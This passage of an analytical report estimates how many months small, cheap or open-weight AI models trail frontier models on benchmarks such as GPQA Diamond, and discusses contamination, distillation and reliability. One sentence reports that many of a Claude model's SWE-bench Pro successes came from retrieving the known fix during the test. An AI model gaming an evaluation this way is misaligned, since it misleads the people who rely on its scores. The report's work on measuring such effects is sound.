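Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record scores of all models and another to those of small models, then averaged the number of months between the lines. It used existing test scores instead of running compressed models on a card, so the lag probably leaves out any loss of quality from compression. That loss can be hard to measure on a consumer card. For example, *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4*, a compressed version of a 2026 model, takes up 19.5 gigabytes, while the original takes up 55.6. Its developers don't report how much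 quality it lost, because the original doesn't fit on the 32-gigabyte card that runs the compressed version.

Some small models had no published scores, which could overstate the lag. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the benchmarks show. The lag was longest on LMArena, but small models were catching up there, gaining 125 rating points a year while the frontier gained 80.

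### Lags by score

An average can't show whether the lag is getting shorter, so the table below lists the lag for individual GPQA Diamond scores. Epoch AI published the scores and release dates used to calculate these lags, but didn't calculate the lags itself.

| Score | First model to reach it | First small model to reach it | Lag in months | Lag if the limit stays at 28 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
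| 31% | GPT-4, June 2023 | Phi-3 Medium, April 2024 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 42% | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 | 10.4 | 13.2 |
| 47% | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| 54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 62% | o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, January 2025 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
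| 75% | o1, December 2024 | none by August 15, 2025 | at least 8.3 | at least 8.3 |

The last column is included because the models with about 32 billion parameters exceed Epoch AI's 28 billion limit for the RTX 4090 and became eligible only when the RTX 5090 went on sale at the end of January 2025. A new card can thus end a lag without a new model, as a price cut can. With the limit fixed at 28 billion, Microsoft's Phi 4 was the first small model to reach 42%, 47% and 54%, all in December 2024.

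The first lag may be about three months too short, since the table starts with the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

The lags that have ended fell from over 10 months to about 4. They average 7.4 months, the same as Epoch AI's figure from fitted lines. The shortest ended when DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into an existing 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

The lag at 75% interrupts this trend. When Epoch AI published its study, no small model had matched o1's score in over eight months, about twice as long as the previous lag. o1 had completed an unusually large jump in the frontier score, from 62% to 75% in 12 weeks. Small models quickly reached the lower part of that range. A model from LG scored 66% in March 2025, 3.4 months after o1, but the next version didn't reach 74% until July.

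That score of 74% was one point short, or about two questions out of 198. Counting it as a match would make the lag 7.3 months. The one-point gap may mean little, because the frontier scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and most of the small models' scores came from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI notes that combining sources adds variation, since they don't all test models in the same way.

The other measures in Epoch AI's data don't show the same decline. The next table gives the lag for each model that set a record, starting with Claude 3 Opus because some earlier models have no scores on these tests:

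| First model to reach the score | MMLU-Pro lag in months | Intelligence Index lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 8.5 | not a record |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | not a record | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated October 2024 | 6.2 | not a record |
| o1, December 2024 | at least 8.3 | 7.8 |

These lags mostly stay between 6 and 9 months. On the Intelligence Index, a small model matched o1 by the end of July 2025. The drop to four months on GPQA Diamond therefore seems more likely to be specific to that benchmark, or to a few releases, than part of a general trend.

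### When the 75% lag ended

A model that runs on one consumer graphics card had matched o1's GPQA Diamond score by February 2026. Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 series that month, according to Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives the 27-billion-parameter version a score of 86%. If that was the first small model to pass 75%, the lag was 14 or 15 months.

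The lag may have ended earlier. Wizwand's *Scientific Reasoning on GPQA Diamond (avg@3)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 82.2% for Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking, a model with three billion parameters, on December 6, 2025. That would make the lag 12 months. Wizwand's scores for three Qwen models are two to four points higher than the ones Epoch AI used, but Nanbeige's score would still be above 75% after subtracting four points.

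The estimated trend depends heavily on the 75% lag. Without it, the average lag falls by almost half, from 9.1 months for the first three lags in the GPQA Diamond table to 4.8 months for the next two. Adding it to the second group raises that group's average to 7.2 months if the lag was 12 months, or to about 8 if it was 14 or 15, and the fall is then small enough to be chance.

### Scores first reached in 2025 and 2026

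Frontier models reached three more GPQA Diamond scores in 2025 that small models have since matched. An earlier small model may have matched each of them first, so the lags are maximums:

| Score | First model to reach it in Epoch AI's data | Small model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Qwen3.5 27B, February 2026 | at most 11 months |
| 85% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated June 2025 | Qwen3.5 27B, February 2026 | at most 9 months |
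| 87% | Grok 4, July 2025 | Qwen3.8 27B, August 2026 | at most 13 months |

The last row relies on Qwen's own tests, in which Qwen3.8 27B scored 89.2%. The previous version, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 87.8% in the same tests, so the lag at 87% was probably shorter than 13 months.

These figures are compatible with a return to the longer lags of 2023, or with a lag closer to Epoch AI's average of seven months. They are not evidence that the four-month lag of early 2025 became normal.

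Again, no model that runs on one consumer graphics card has reached the higher scores yet, so those lags are still open. In Qwen's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3%, two points more than Qwen3.8 27B, although Anthropic had released it six months earlier. The best score of any model is now about 96%, so the benchmark is nearly saturated. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3%, and OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* gives Gemini 4 Argon 96.5% as of November 19, 2026.

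On the Intelligence Index, the lag for small models has been shorter. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 at medium effort both scored 42. OpenAI released GPT-5 about six months before the Qwen3.5 series came out. The lag could be longer, since another model may have reached 42 before GPT-5.

Artificial Analysis dates the release of Qwen3.8 27B to August 14, 2026. Three days later, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna was level with GPT-5.4, released in March, on a slightly earlier version of the Index. If they were still level on the newer version, Qwen3.8 27B was just over five months behind GPT-5.4.

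The difference between the two benchmarks fits the earlier explanation that GPQA Diamond is hard for small models because it requires a lot of knowledge. Qwen3.5 27B did better than GPT-5 at agent tasks but much worse on a test of factual knowledge.

But small models trail by much more on the newest version of the Index. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on version 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*), 30 points below Claude Fable 5.1. On version 4 the difference was 14 points, though the two scores may come from slightly different releases of that version. Estimating how many months behind Qwen3.8 27B is on the new tests would require running older frontier models on them.

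As of late 2026, Qwen3.8 27B is still one of the two best models of its size. It scores 303 on the Progress Index in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, behind Nanbeige4.3-33B at 306.

### Open-weight models of any size

Without the size limit, open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), or 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap varied a great deal and at times disappeared. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

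Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) for January 1 to May 28, 2026. It describes the gap as slightly larger than before. This is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed its method.

The 2025 study compared the dates on which the two groups reached the same score. The 2026 study took the best open-weight model on each day and looked for the last date when the frontier model was not significantly better, meaning that the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled datasets.

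The newer method also starts counting later than the affordability lag, from the end of a frontier model's lead instead of the beginning. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 reached 150 points in August 2025, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 passed that score 8.4 months later, in April 2026. The lag is only five months when counted from November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out with a higher score than Kimi K2.6's.

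Even the 8.4-month lag depends on small differences in score. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model released 13 days before Kimi K2.6, scored 0.06 points lower than GPT-5. On a different scale, the newsletter writer datamager found that open-weight models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after its release. According to Conffab's summary of a talk about Artificial Analysis's data, the lag has ranged from roughly three to nine months since mid-2023.

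The gap may have narrowed again after the period Epoch AI covered. datamager found that Kimi K3 brought open-weight models closer to the frontier than at any time since early 2023. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in August, about three points below Claude Opus 5, released the month before.

Epoch AI thinks its 2026 figure may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Closed developers also don't release all of their best models, and the comparison includes only models with enough public results.

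### Why an open model can still be expensive

The lag for open-weight models measures how long it takes until anyone can download a model with a given score, whatever that model costs to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026), about 70 times as many as an RTX 5090 can hold. Even at four bits each, the parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes. Storing them would require 48 of these cards, costing up to $120,000, not counting memory for the cache or the computers to hold the cards.

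Few individuals will buy such a system, so most people use a large open-weight model through a company that hosts it. Their cost is then the price per task, as it is for a closed model. Kimi K3 cost 94 cents per task in July 2026, which is under a ceiling of $1 but far above one of 10 cents. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model that nobody can download, cost about 4 cents after its price cut, so it did more than Kimi K3 to shorten the wait for buyers on a small budget.

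A model that fits on one card isn't necessarily cheap per task. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8 27B, when hosted by a company and run at its highest effort setting, takes 28.8 minutes and costs $3.53 per task on version 5 of the Index. Meta's Muse Ember costs 14 cents per task and scores 36 on the same version, compared with Qwen's 20. Much of the cost difference probably comes from cached input, which is typically priced about 25 times higher for Qwen than for Muse Ember.

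The owner of a card doesn't pay the hosting price, but has to run many tasks to recover the cost of the card. If an RTX 5090 ran Qwen3.8 27B at the speed Artificial Analysis measured, one task at a time, it would finish 50 tasks a day. A $2,500 card would have to run day and night for almost a year before its cost per task fell to Muse Ember's 14 cents, not counting electricity or the rest of the computer. Owning the card makes more sense for people who can't send their data to an outside company, or who already have one for games.

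## Whether an equal score means equal ability

The measured lag ends when a cheap model reaches the frontier model's score. This assumes that the cheap model can now do what the frontier model did. If it can't, the measured lag is too short.

*How far behind are open models?* suggests how large the error could be. It covers nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't simply download, with about 110 threshold crossings in all. Open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. In both groups, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. The groups share no benchmarks, so their agreement makes the trend more believable, even if the public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half.

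### Leaked questions and training for the test

Public benchmark questions gradually spread across the web, where developers collect training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 10% of the AIME 2024 problems and 0.9% of GPQA's questions in a web crawl from January 2025, about a year after the AIME contest. The cheap model that ends a lag usually comes out later than the frontier model that starts it, so the questions have had more time to enter its training data. Leaks therefore tend to make the lag look too short.

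*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that four open-weight base models, which have only been pre-trained, reproduced test questions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 35% of GPQA's main set, which includes the Diamond questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA's main set.

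Counting every leaked question as wrong lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's average falls only from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction is too strict, since a model might be able to solve some of the questions it has memorized. But both models belong to "Flash" lines, a name developers usually give to their cheaper models, so the contrast between them suggests that leaks depend more on the developer than on the price.

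Leaks can also make a lag look too long if they raise the expensive model's score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that larger models can memorize more text. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding signs that all the frontier models it examined had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. A model can also look up an answer during the test. According to Cursor, which makes a coding tool, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on the related SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the known fix.

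Developers can also raise a score without any leak, by training a model on large numbers of tasks that resemble the benchmark's. The benchmark MaxxBench checks for this by slightly changing 89 programming tasks, altering the requirements or the starting code and updating the tests to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. The comparison also didn't include a closed model, so it can't show whether open-weight models gain more from such training.

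Contamination may be getting worse. On 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for the earlier Kimi K3. If contamination from public tests increases with each generation of models, the lag on those tests will appear to shrink even if cheap models aren't catching up any faster. Other measures have the same weakness. For example, Zhu's price index fell more slowly without the six benchmarks suspected of contamination.

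Training on a benchmark can still teach a model something useful. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained a French-English model on the test sets of several benchmarks. The model's scores also rose on some benchmarks left out of this training, by as much as 17 points on one medical test.

### What distillation may lose

Distillation could produce the same mismatch between score and ability if it covers a limited set of tasks. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticizes the "retention assumption", the belief that a small model with its teacher's score has kept the teacher's ability. Measuring the affordability lag relies on a similar assumption. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites research in which small models kept their teacher's accuracy but not its structured reasoning.

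In Epoch AI's reply to Ord, Denain wrote that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that part of the rapid fall in prices might be an artifact of benchmarks, on which such models do disproportionately well. Distillation can also expose the smaller model to test material, even if its developer carefully removed the test from the training data, because a teacher model trained on the test may reproduce parts of it in its outputs.

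Distillation may not always make a model narrower. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation during pre-training improved a model's predictions by up to 8.9% on unfamiliar kinds of text, compared with 4.3% on text like its training data. However, the experiment measured text prediction, not performance on tasks. The evidence that distillation makes models brittle is also mostly indirect, since outsiders rarely know which commercial models are distilled.

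### Scores near the top

A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved can make very different models look equal. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares several models on GPQA Diamond and on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

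| Model | GPQA Diamond | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 80.1% |

The five models score within about 5 points of one another on GPQA Diamond, where the standard error is around 2 points, but their scores on PortBench span 38 points. GLM-5.2 ties with Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but trails it by 19 points on PortBench.

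Saturation can make a lag look shorter or longer than it really is. The first model to reach 90% may have had far more ability than it needed, so a cheap model could match its score with much less. At 96%, the remaining questions may be flawed or ambiguous, so a cheap model could miss the threshold for months through bad luck.

Lenient grading also hides differences. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter checks to half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and rejected about a fifth of the solutions it examined. The top five agents lost an average of 14.6 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. METR (2026) asked open-source maintainers to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers would have rejected many.

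### From open models to cheap models

The difference between public and private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* doesn't apply directly to cheap models, because an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can cost far more per task than a closed one such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

Leaks may not explain the whole difference either. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to the Chinese developers and use other hosting companies instead, some of which may run the models slightly worse. Some of the private tests aren't completely private, and they also test different abilities from the public ones. All three benchmarks that the study classes as reasoning tests are private, so weak reasoning would look much like an effect of secrecy.

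CAISI provides more direct evidence about cheap models. In April 2026, it gave several models the same tests with the same software and token budgets. The table compares two cheap ones, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two leading models in February.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 87% | 90% | 91% |
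| Mock AIME 2025 | Public | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 73% | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | Public | 32% | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | no result | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench | Private | 41% | 44% | 60% |

The cheap models are close to Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks and 14 to 19 points behind on the others where they have results. The pattern isn't limited to open-weight models, since GPT-5.4 mini is closed. Secret questions can't be the only reason for the gap, because the security test is public and the cheap models do badly on it too. Its 285 challenges are difficult and require a model to work as an agent, which may matter as much as whether anyone has seen them.

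The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro was level with frontier models about two months old on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

### Long tasks and repeated runs

An average score doesn't show whether a model succeeds at the same tasks every time. Suppose two models both score 80% on a test of 100 tasks. One always solves the same 80 tasks, and the other has an 80% chance of solving each task in each run. Over five runs, the first model solves 80 tasks all five times, but the second solves only about 33 all five times. A buyer who can't check the answers would much prefer the first.

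*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by running 19 models five times on each of its tasks, which involve a series of requests to business software. When one success in five runs was enough, all the models scored within 7 points of one another, but when all five runs had to succeed, the spread was 44 points. Requiring five successes lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 26.3 points, compared with 1.8 to 3.8 for frontier models.

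Small models aren't always erratic, however. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that smaller ones were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The two results are compatible, because the studies measure different things. The consistency score used by Rabanser and colleagues is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

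where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that a model always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent, just like one that it always solves. That is useful to know, but a buyer needs the model to succeed.

Longer tasks can widen the difference between models that look equal on short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a simple task with many steps. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. If errors were independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right would complete 100 steps 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right would do so 90% of the time. Real agents may do better than this, since they can notice and repair mistakes. On chains of 20 subtasks, Wan and colleagues observed success rates 33 percentage points higher than the product of the individual rates.

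Adding realistic complications to a test can also change how models rank. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with the same tasks with several hazards added. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from a tie for third place on the clean versions to eighth on the difficult ones, while GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth to first. But the five best models on the clean tasks lost 46.7 points on average, almost twice as much as the five worst, partly because they started with higher scores. The study therefore doesn't show that weaker models are generally more fragile.

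Expensive models also don't always score well on newly written tasks. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of software tasks that experts wrote from scratch, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Every other model, including the expensive Claude Fable 5.1, scored 8.6% or less. Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once (47, compared with 36 for Astra), but Astra was more reliable, solving 15 tasks on all five runs, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5.

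### Reasons to trust the scores

The price of matching an old score has also fallen quickly on WeirdML, which is private, and ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles are semi-private, so leaked questions can't be the main reason for the decline. The price fell on FrontierMath too, but that is weaker evidence because OpenAI made both models in the comparison and has had access to FrontierMath problems.

Public and private tests sometimes give similar lags. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran most of the tests themselves and found that GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months. CAISI's evaluation, which includes private tests, also put GLM-5.2 at about the level of GPT-5.2.

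Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI, which seems to contradict the growing lag in *How far behind are open models?*. Much of the disagreement comes from how they treat DeepSeek-R1. *How far behind are open models?* counts R1 as matching o1-preview on several thresholds after 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues, who combine several tests into one score, find that the original R1 fell short and that an updated version caught up after 8.5 months. Open-weight models needed five or six months in 2026, which is slower than the first figure but faster than the second. Cloutier and colleagues have only one or two pairs of models per era, so their result is weak evidence of a trend. They also acknowledge that developers can train for public benchmarks, and they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scores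 higher in their tests.

Many buyers, though, need only the tested ability. A group like Dichter's, which only has to check papers for a reused dataset, can try a cheap model on a few hundred of them and compare its answers with a person's. The group doesn't need a model that can also run a long software project on its own.

An unreliable model can be useful if the buyer can recognize a correct result and try again. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored highest of any model in Wan and colleagues' tests when one success in five attempts was enough. Its July version cost roughly 1.7 cents per task on the Intelligence Index, so five attempts at that price would cost less than 9 cents. A buyer who can check the results might therefore have a much shorter lag than one who can't.

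### Correcting a measured lag

A more reliable estimate keeps the same cost ceiling but changes the tests:

1. Use several benchmarks that cover different abilities, including long agent tasks. Lambert (2026) warns that a single distance between open and closed models hides which abilities the open ones have matched. Leave out thresholds where the benchmark no longer separates the leading models.
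2. Prefer private tests, or tests written after developers had finished training all the models involved. As *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out, a recent publication date isn't enough to guarantee a clean test.
3. Run the expensive and the cheap models in the same harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that developers often publish scores with very little information about the setup. CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers and first reproduced some of the developers' scores, to rule out mistakes in its configuration.
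4. If only public tests are available, calculate the lag once with the reported scores and again with every leaked question counted as wrong, for both the expensive and the cheap models.
5. Run each task several times. Report one lag for the average score and another for success on every run, and include the cost of any retries.
6. Report the range of lags across benchmarks as well as the median, with open lags as minimums.

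No fixed correction can replace these steps. The lag for open-weight models was roughly twice as long on private tests, or about four months longer. Doubling the 11-week lag for GPT-6 Astra's score would give about five months, and adding four months would give six and a half. Neither adjustment has much support here, because OpenAI made both models in the comparison and neither is open-weight.

The measured lag can vary widely with the choice of tests, as it does for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model cost 4 cents per task on the Intelligence Index in June 2026. If it cost about the same when it came out in April, frontier performance became available for under 10 cents per task after two months by DeepSeek's choice of tests, or after eight months by CAISI's. On PortBench, it scored 44%, still 16 points below Opus 4.6, so the lag on that test had not yet ended.
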